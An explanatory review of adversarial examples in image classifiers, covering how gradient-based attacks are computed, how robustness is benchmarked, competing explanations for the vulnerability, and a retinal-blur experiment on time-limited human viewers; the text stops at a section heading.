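# Adversarial examples and the differences between human and machine vision

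## Adversarial examples, two visual systems and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In images, the alteration can be tiny. In the best-known case, a neural network correctly recognises a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon after an attacker shifts the pixel values by less than one step on the usual 256-step scale, a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The two pictures look the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014, and researchers have since reduced it but not eliminated it.

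One explanation is that networks and people respond to different things in the same image. If so, networks designed to imitate the primate visual system, or trained to respond more like humans, should be harder to fool. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have built many such networks. They have also shown adversarial images to people and monkeys to test whether brains are as immune as they seem. The strength of the evidence from all this work depends heavily on how the experimenters designed their attacks and what they counted as a success.

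### What counts as an adversarial example

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) uses a definition that co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to write, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. People often add that the change must be imperceptible, or that the model's answer must differ from a human's. Under either condition, no image could count as an adversarial example for a human, because an image that changes someone's answer has changed what that person perceives, and human judgement cannot differ from itself.

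So a mistake has to mean a departure from the right answer. Whether a number is prime, for example, doesn't depend on opinion, even though people in a hurry would often get it wrong. The right answer is harder to define for a perturbed photograph, because the image no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues adopt the convention that the correct label is the one people gave the clean image, assuming that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. Robustness benchmarks rely on the same assumption, which weakens as the permitted change grows, because an attacker allowed to change enough of the image could replace the animal with a different one.

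Many adversarial examples are easy to see. One research group made a patch that looks a little like a toaster and causes classifiers to label scenes containing the patch as "toaster".

### How an attacker computes one

A classifier takes an image x and gives a probability to each class. During training, engineers measure its error with a loss function L(x, y), where y is the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, which is near zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training changes the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to push the loss up:

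maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars denote the size of δ, which most work measures with the maximum norm, written L∞. This is the largest change to any single number in the image, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Some studies use the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels. The attack succeeds if the most probable class is no longer y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong class, y_target, and minimises −log P(y_target | x + δ) under the same kind of limit.

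In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the network, including its gradients: for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The same procedure that engineers use for training, backpropagation, supplies them. The cheapest attack takes one step and uses only the sign of each gradient, δ = ε · sign(∇L). With ε = 8/255, on four made-up pixel values:

| Original value | Gradient of the loss | Change | Attacked value |
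|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.02 | +8 | 128 |
| 64 | −0.5 | −8 | 56 |
| 200 | +0.0003 | +8 | 208 |
| 251 | +0.1 | +8, cut off at the top of the scale | 255 |

The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but the attack still changes it by the full 8. This is the correct choice under the maximum norm, because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

As long as the loss is roughly linear near x, these small pushes together raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so if all the gradients were of equal size, signs that match the gradients would raise the loss √3072, or about 55, times as much as random signs typically would. For a 224 × 224 image, with 150,528 numbers, the factor is about 388. This is why random noise of the same strength usually has so little effect.

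The linear approximation fails further from x, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. With a budget of 8, the pixel that started at 120 may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. If it has reached 127 and the next step would add 2, PGD sets it to 128. Attackers usually start from a random point within the permitted range and may restart several times, because a single run can get stuck.

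All this requires the network's gradients. An attacker who lacks them can compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it also fools the target, which is called transfer. Transfer is surprisingly common. Elsayed and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found it between networks with different architectures and training data, and even from a neural network to a decision tree, which works on quite different principles. Some adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed. An image optimised to fool several models at once is more likely to fool another one. Nobody has the gradients of a human brain either, so attacks on people have to rely on transfer.

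### Robust accuracy and its limits

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define it strictly as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can check every such perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack could find perturbations that the others missed and lower the figure.

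The instructions for *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, include an example of how one network's measured robustness depends on the attack. The network classifies 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack. A stock PGD attack leaves 29 correct (58%), and a better-tuned version leaves 27. Another version with a different loss function then makes the network misclassify one more image, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%.

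AutoAttack, the standard test on *RobustBench*, makes this kind of escalation routine by running a fixed set of four attacks. Three are white-box attacks. Two of these are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and the third looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks. When researchers applied AutoAttack to published defences, they almost always measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For one adversarially trained network, the figure fell from a reported 58% to 53.42%.

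For some small networks, mathematicians can also put a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. One such network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, compared with 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the attack failed to find an existing adversarial example for at most 0.4% of the test images. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and the larger, more accurate networks on the leaderboard usually have no such proof to check the attack against.

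The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. At each step of training, engineers attack the current network and then adjust its weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

minimise over the weights the average of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In practice, a few PGD steps approximate the inner maximum. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four networks that had been trained with three steps at a budget of 4/255. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so this training takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) treats this extra computation as the main obstacle to larger models and datasets.

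Adversarial training also gives rather specific protection, against small changes measured in one particular way. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while the others got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. But a person who can recognise a panda can usually recognise it in fog too.

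### Defences that hide their gradients

A defence can make attacks fail without making the network more robust. Suppose an engineer rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the network's input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to step in. Measured robust accuracy rises sharply, but the adversarial images still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can also happen by accident. If a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss is zero too.

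The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs against the particular defence. Two entries on RobustBench's list show how much this can matter. MeanSparse adds an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the strongest network on the list from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack cut that to 73.10%, below the network's original score. Another group attached a module based on differential equations to a network that scores 66.56%. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once evaluators also tried adversarial images computed on the original network. This is a classic symptom of masking, since an attacker with full access to a network should not do worse than one who uses images computed on a different network.

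Randomness needs its own treatment, and it matters a great deal for biological models because neurons are noisy. If a network adds fresh noise r on every run, the gradient from a single run mostly reflects that run's noise. An attacker who follows it wanders about, and the defence looks strong. The proper target is the average loss over the noise:

maximise E_r[L(x + δ, y; r)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

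The attacker estimates the network's gradient by running the network many times on the same image and averaging the results, a method called expectation over transformation. As a hypothetical example, if the average gradient at a pixel is 0.01 and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05, one run gives the correct sign 58% of the time. The mean of 100 runs gives it 98% of the time but takes a hundred times as much computation. Scoring also has to use repeated runs, because the same attacked image may fool the network on one run and not on the next.

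If a noisy network withstands an attack that averages over many samples of the noise, the noise may be making the network more robust. A single-sample attack can't show whether the noise does this or only disrupts the attack. The same applies to a defence that randomly crops or shifts the image to imitate eye movements.

### The primate visual system beside a feedforward network

A standard image classifier receives a rectangular grid of pixels of uniform resolution. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input to compute weighted sums, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and compare the patches with one another. In the usual versions of both, information flows once from input to output, and the same image always produces the same answer.

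Primate vision differs from this at the first stage, because the retina samples the world unevenly. Elsayed and colleagues take the fovea, the region of high resolution, to be about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of three fingers at arm's length. Resolution falls off linearly further out. An attacker may place fine detail near the edge of an image, where an eye fixed on the middle could not see it. Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a blurring "retinal" layer in front of their networks before testing adversarial images on people. The eye also jumps to a new point a few times a second, in movements called saccades, so the brain builds its view of a scene from a series of differently blurred samples.

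Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1. A typical V1 neuron responds to one small patch of the visual field, and most strongly to an edge or a set of stripes of a particular angle and width. Modellers usually describe this response with a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out towards its borders. When an animal sees the same image many times, the neuron's spike count varies with a variance close to its mean, so a neuron that averages ten spikes will often fire seven or thirteen.

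The pathway for object recognition, called the ventral stream, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in later areas respond to larger parts of the visual field and to more complicated shapes, and the pattern of activity in IT carries enough information to tell objects apart despite changes in position and size. Deep networks partly resemble this pathway, in that activity in their deeper layers predicts recordings from the pathway in primates. This is one reason to expect that adversarial images might carry over between the two.

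The visual cortex is wired differently from a feedforward network, however. Elsayed and colleagues point out that it has many times more feedback than feedforward connections, and that many signals also travel within each area. Later areas can therefore change the activity of earlier ones while the person is still looking. To make the brain behave more like a feedforward network, experimenters show an image for a fraction of a second and then cover it with a meaningless pattern, which leaves little time for feedback to act.

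Building any of these differences into a machine does not guarantee robustness. Blur is differentiable, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through it. An attacker can handle random gaze and neural noise by averaging gradients over random samples. Feedback that runs for a fixed number of rounds amounts to a deeper network with repeated layers, which an attacker can also differentiate, though this takes more computation. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these features helps.

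### Current scores on RobustBench

Any new defence has to beat adversarial training or add something to it. RobustBench reports each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and under the best known adaptive attack, and uses the lower figure. Its two main image collections are CIFAR-10, with 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 figures below date from April 2026 and the ImageNet figures from March 2025. Both sets of figures use the maximum norm.

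| Test set and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training as of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
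| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, best entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The zeros are the baseline for any paper reporting that a change to an ordinary network raised its robust accuracy to 10 or 20%. The best CIFAR-10 entry used a very large network and 300 million additional synthetic images, so a fairer comparison for a small experimental model is the 18-layer network that reaches 52.48% robust accuracy with no extra images. On ImageNet, the natural reference point is a ResNet-50, and its robust version has about 12 points lower clean accuracy than the standard one.

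Scores from different test samples are also hard to compare. Reznik and colleagues list a Swin-L at 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images, while RobustBench lists the corresponding Swin-L at 59.56%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.5 points either way, so a two-point improvement is weak evidence that a model is more robust.

*RobustBench* (Croce and colleagues, 2020) excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use any randomness or run an optimisation loop when they process an image, on the grounds that these features often only make gradient-based attacks harder. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. The rule is sensible, but it excludes many biologically inspired defences, because noisy neurons, random gaze and some forms of feedback are much of what a model of the brain would contain. Evidence about the robustness of these defences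 therefore comes from whichever attacks their inventors or critics chose to run.

RobustBench has no human score, and nobody could produce one, since a white-box attack on a person would require the gradients of their brain. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, then make the more careful claim that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Only this second claim has been directly testable.

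## How a difference in perception could produce adversarial examples

The idea that adversarial examples come from a difference in perception combines three claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

The difference claim is that machines and people respond to different properties of an image. Every adversarial example trivially proves this, because the network's answer changes and the person's does not. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, makes the claim exact for linear classifiers. Adversarial examples exist when an image lies further from the true boundary between two classes than from the classifier's boundary, because an attacker can then cross the classifier's boundary without reaching the true one. But this describes adversarial examples without explaining them. The difference claim begins to explain them when researchers can identify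 the properties without running an attack, for example by showing that a network can recognise objects from patterns that people can't use. One candidate is networks' tendency to rely on texture where people rely on shape. It would count against the claim if perturbations computed on networks reliably pushed people towards the same wrong answers, and some experiments have found effects of this kind.

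The causal claim is that networks are vulnerable because they lack a particular feature of biological vision, such as a fovea or feedback. To support it, an experimenter has to vary that feature and hold everything else fixed, including network size, training data and image resolution. A robust network without the feature would show that the feature isn't necessary. Adversarially trained networks already come close to showing this for most candidate features. The best one on RobustBench has no fovea, noisy neurons or feedback.

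The remedy claim is that adding the feature would remove the vulnerability. The test is an adaptive attack on a network with the feature and on a matched network without it. The remedy claim can be false even if the cause claim is true, because the feature may only work alongside the rest of the brain. It can also be true when the cause claim is false, just as glasses correct short-sightedness even though a lack of glasses doesn't cause it.

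Several rival accounts say where the vulnerability comes from. Human-like design looks promising under some of them and nearly irrelevant under others.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds the results, so the one-step sign attack raises the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the total rises by 0.03 for 100 inputs and by 47 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

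Deep networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If those parts cause the problem, the same attack should also do a lot of damage to deep networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The budget is large, but people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. Linearity would also help explain transfer, since networks that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. When the deeper network and the linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

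This account suggests a repair using units that respond strongly only near a learned template or that level off at high input, which have an obvious biological counterpart. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function network, a shallow network of template units. It still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Low confidence might be useful to an engineer who can discard uncertain answers, but it doesn't improve robust accuracy, which counts every wrong label. Deeper networks with enough of this behaviour to resist attack were also hard to train.

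Salvatore and colleagues point out that linearity can't easily account for how much stronger PGD is than a one-step attack, which is a problem if linearity is meant to be a complete explanation. They also cite Tanay and Griffin (2016). *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to boundaries that tilt until they run close to the data, along directions in which real images hardly vary. The number of inputs can't explain the difference between machines and people either, since the eye has far more light receptors than a standard test image has numbers, so whatever protects people has to lie in how the brain combines its inputs.

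### Rare errors that are always nearby

In a second account, adversarial examples can arise without any difference in perception. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

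The explanation lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and suppose all those errors sit together in a cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them furthest from everything else. On an ordinary globe this cap would reach only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and most points would be a long way off. In 500 dimensions almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of the area has to extend to about 6 degrees short of it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance d to the nearest error obeys

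d ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n)

where p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99 and n = 500, Φ⁻¹(p)/√n is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The bound holds for any classifier, including a brain. If natural images were like these spheres, people who made ordinary mistakes would also have adversarial examples close to almost everything they look at, and researchers would fail to find those examples only because they don't have the brain's gradients. A fovea or a layer of noisy neurons would help only as far as it reduced ordinary errors.

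Natural images are probably not like these spheres, though. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, so geometry would allow a classifier with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust. Even on the spheres, a simple network of the right form learned to classify perfectly when it had unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier that resists small perturbations there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Human-like design could therefore still help, but these results give no reason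 to expect that it will.

### Useful patterns that people don't notice

The best evidence for the difference claim comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. Each image x has a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image.

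A made-up example shows why training favours fragile features. Suppose a classifier can take two measurements of an image. Measurement A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right label 84% of the time. Measurement B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. Training for accuracy will favour B. If an attacker shifts either measurement by 0.2 towards the wrong class, A is still right 79% of the time, but B is right only 2% of the time. A person who couldn't see differences as small as 0.1 would have to rely on A.

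Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain patterns like B. They trained an ordinary network, applied a small targeted perturbation to each training image to make the network give it a new label, and stored the perturbed image under that label. To a person, the images in the resulting training set look mislabelled. The researchers then trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

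In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave every class a fixed replacement, so all the cats might be labeled "dog". The fixed version is a harsher test, because a network that learns what cats look like will then call real cats dogs.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
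| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The second network can only have learned from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs.

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the results failed. Researchers disagreed about how to interpret them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carried traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set, so leakage accounts for part of the result on that set. It scored 6.81%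 after training on the fixed-label set, which is worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain the 43.7% result.

Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can also learn from unperturbed images that another network has labelled wrongly. If a mediocre network calls every green image a frog, another network can still learn from those labels the partly useful rule that green suggests frog. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They argue, rightly it seems, that it supports their position, because nothing would pass from one network to the next if the perturbations contained only patterns that are useless on real photographs.

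The most important objection comes from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, keep giving the correct label. At a budget of 8/255, these attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target, but only 0.8% of them transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the mislabelled images scored 2.5% on normal test images, against 23.7% when Nakkiran used ordinary PGD. He also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, and gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. A network that had memorised those wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of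 0.01, although a simple rule would have withstood 0.9.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that every adversarial example comes from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that directly use non-robust features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs". The distinction matters for design because a network that ignored every pattern people ignore could still have such bugs, and a white-box attacker would find them.

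The mislabelling experiment is evidence against anatomy as the cause of adversarial examples. Standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and the photographs contain many such patterns that people don't seem to use. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on these images gave an ordinary network substantial robust accuracy without any biological components, although making the images had required a robust network. The researchers conclude that robust and interpretable models will need "human priors" in training, meaning built-in assumptions about which patterns should count. Training a network on human responses might supply these assumptions directly, whereas a blurring front end would do so only if the fragile patterns lie in the detail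 it removes.

### Networks that accept almost anything

Salvatore and colleagues offer the most literal version of the perceptual explanation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images for which the network gives c a probability above 90%. The "cat" manifold of a good classifier contains most photographs of cats, and they wanted to know what else it contains.

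To find out, they start from an image whose pixel values are drawn at random between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient of ln p(cat|x), change the image slightly in the direction that raises p(cat|x), reset any value that has left the 0–1 range, and repeat until p(cat|x) passes 0.9. The procedure works like a targeted PGD attack with no limit on how far the image can move from its starting point. They collect up to a million such images per class.

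They then measured how many directions the images spread out in. Principal component analysis gives the variance λ of a set of images along each of a series of perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is equal in two directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in the first direction. For 32 × 32 colour images, the maximum ratio is 3,072.

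A standard CIFAR-10 network scored about 3,060. CIFAR-10's photographs of a single class scored about 10, or about 20 by another method that compares distances between neighbouring images. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 scored over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". They argue that if the network's cat region fills nearly all of image space, any photograph of a dog must lie close to it, and a small change to the photograph will move it inside.

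They make the argument precise with a toy model, in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, this term is 3,052/6, or 508.7, for d = 20, and 12/6, or 2, for d = 3,060. The second term covers points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions it does occupy. Their full estimates fall from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

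That is a large fall, but a squared distance of 50 is still well beyond an attacker's reach, because a budget of 8/255 allows at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The toy model therefore explains why high-dimensional regions are closer, but not why they are close enough to attack. Real networks fit the argument better than the ellipsoids do. The measured squared distance was about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Distances were slightly smaller when the search began from a photograph.

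Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, although they weren't trained to, and the most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250. In nearly all cases, the sampled images looked like noise to people. Recognisable animals appeared only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the lowest participation ratios, such as a deer from a manifold with a ratio of 80.

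### Whether the dimension gap is a fair comparison

The human figure of 10 to 20 describes only photographs. People also recognise cats in cartoons, in negatives and through heavy static, but Salvatore and colleagues did not ask anyone which other images they would call a cat. The standard network confidently recognises most of the same photographs, so its figure would also be about 10 if both measurements used only photographs. The whole gap arises because the search went beyond photographs for the network but not for people.

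In one sense the human set must have all 3,072 dimensions, because a cat photograph remains a cat after a slight change in any direction. This is why adversarial examples are surprising. The participation ratio is less sensitive to such changes because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. For example, suppose a set of photographs has a pixel standard deviation of 0.25 and a participation ratio of 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel, which anyone would notice, raises the ratio only to about 13. Cartoons and negatives would raise it by an unknown amount. People surely reject most of the noise images that the network classifies as cats, so there is a real difference, but its size is unknown.

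The network's figure also depends on the search. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, and a million samples of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network's cat region lies close to random noise, the search barely changes the image and the ratio stays near the maximum. If the region is far away, the search has to add more structure and the ratio drops. Some of the correlation between dimension and distance may therefore come from the method. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a string of random letters also gave a manifold of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the measure may reflect how a network handles noise in general more than how it represents any one concept.

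### Whether high dimension causes the vulnerability

Adversarial training could produce the correlation with robustness by changing both quantities separately, because it also makes networks less confident. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60 to 70%, while standard ones often give 95% or more, so a fixed threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for the robust networks. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a constant greater than one would raise its confidence and enlarge its manifolds without changing any label or its true robust accuracy. Repeating the comparison with every network adjusted to the same average confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

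One of the 18 networks is hard to reconcile with a simple causal explanation. It has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, and its manifolds range from 1,397 dimensions for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog figure is almost as high as the undefended network's 3,060, so a network can gain considerable robustness while some of its manifolds hardly shrink.

If high dimension does cause the vulnerability, some biological features look less promising as defenses. A front end that blurs an image discards fine detail, so the network behind it will classify an image of a cat the same way whatever its fine detail. This makes the network less sensitive to some attacks, but it cannot shrink the set of images classified as cats in the directions that the blur removes. To do that, a network would need a way to reject images that resemble nothing, which is closer to what Goodfellow and colleagues wanted from their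 template units.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that engineers could reduce the dimension directly through new training methods. That would be the right way to test whether high dimension causes the vulnerability, provided that the training used no adversarial images and researchers measured robustness with an adaptive attack. If the dimension fell but robust accuracy stayed near zero, high dimension would be a symptom of the vulnerability rather than its source.

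## The retinal-layer experiment with time-limited viewers

It is hard to test whether perturbations computed on networks push people towards the same wrong answers, because people hardly ever mistake a cat for a dog and the gradients of their brains are unavailable. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*. They computed perturbations on ten networks, relied on these transferring to people, and showed the images so briefly that people made mistakes even on unaltered ones. The conference version changed "Human" in the title to "Time-Limited Humans", which describes the viewers more accurately.

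The researchers put a blurring "retinal" layer in front of their networks to help the attack transfer to people. They did not test whether the layer made the networks harder to fool, but other researchers have studied that question using their own forms of foveal blur.

### How the retinal layer works

The layer blurs each part of the image according to how far it is from the centre of gaze, for a viewer at a known distance d from the screen. The calculation for a point c, measured in metres from the centre of the image, has five steps.

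1. Find the eccentricity, the angle between the point and the centre of gaze: θ = arctan(‖c‖/d).
2. Find the smallest separation the eye can resolve at that angle: r = min(αθ, β). The constant α sets how quickly vision coarsens away from the centre, and β caps the blur.
3. Convert r from an angle to a length on the flat screen, which brings in a factor of 1 + tan²θ, and then to pixels. (The published formula leaves out a further factor of d. This is the same everywhere in the image, so it doesn't affect comparisons between points.)
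4. Find the cutoff frequency, f = π/r, with r now in pixels. If the eye can just separate points 4 pixels apart, the finest pattern it can follow repeats every 8 pixels.
5. Make several copies of the whole image, each blurred with a different cutoff, and build the output pixel by pixel from the two copies whose cutoffs lie on either side of f. A pixel whose cutoff falls halfway between them gets the average of the two.

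The blur reduces contrast gradually as spatial frequency rises. A pattern at the cutoff frequency keeps 37% of its contrast, one at half that frequency keeps 78%, and one at twice that frequency keeps about 2%.

Viewers sat 61 cm from an image 15.24 cm wide. The middle of each edge was about 7.1 degrees from the centre of gaze, a point halfway to that edge was about 3.6 degrees out, and a corner was about 10 degrees out. If the cap β doesn't apply at any of these points, the cutoff frequency at the middle of the edge is about half that at the halfway point, and the cutoff at the corner is about a third of it. Elsayed and colleagues based the blur on measurements of the macaque visual system but don't give the values of α and β, so this example shows how the blur varied across the image but not how strong it was.

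The retinal layer blurs the perturbation as well as the image. A fine checkerboard near the edge would blur to an even grey before it reached the network and have no effect. The gradients pass back through the same blur, which tends to give them the same sign at neighbouring pixels near the edge, so the attack builds coarser patterns there that a person could also see.

### An attack on ten networks at once

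The ten networks were all convolutional and came from two families, Inception and ResNet. The paper describes the retinal layer as sitting in front of all ten, but only five were trained with it. Each of those five scored 3.5 to 5 points lower on clean ImageNet images than an ordinary network with the same architecture. The layer's blur may not account for the whole gap, because the five networks also trained on low-contrast copies of the images.

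Many of ImageNet's classes, such as individual dog breeds, are too specific for most people. The researchers merged some of these into six familiar classes, grouped in three pairs: cat and dog ("pets"), spider and snake ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the dog breeds.

For a photograph of a cat, the attack targeted "dog". It worked like PGD, starting from the clean photograph and taking steps of 2 within a limit of ε = 32. This limit is eight times the 4/255 used in RobustBench's ImageNet test. It is even larger relative to the range of pixel values in these images, which the researchers had compressed to between 40 and 215 to leave room for the perturbation. Viewers could see that the picture had been altered.

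The researchers attacked all the networks together by combining their probabilities with a geometric mean, which a single very low probability pulls down sharply. Suppose one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The ordinary average is about 0.45, but the geometric mean, rescaled so that "dog" and "not dog" add up to 1, is about 0.09. The attack therefore gains little by raising the high probability further and has to raise the low one. This favours patterns that many networks respond to over quirks of a single network, like those Nakkiran exploited.

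### What the viewers saw

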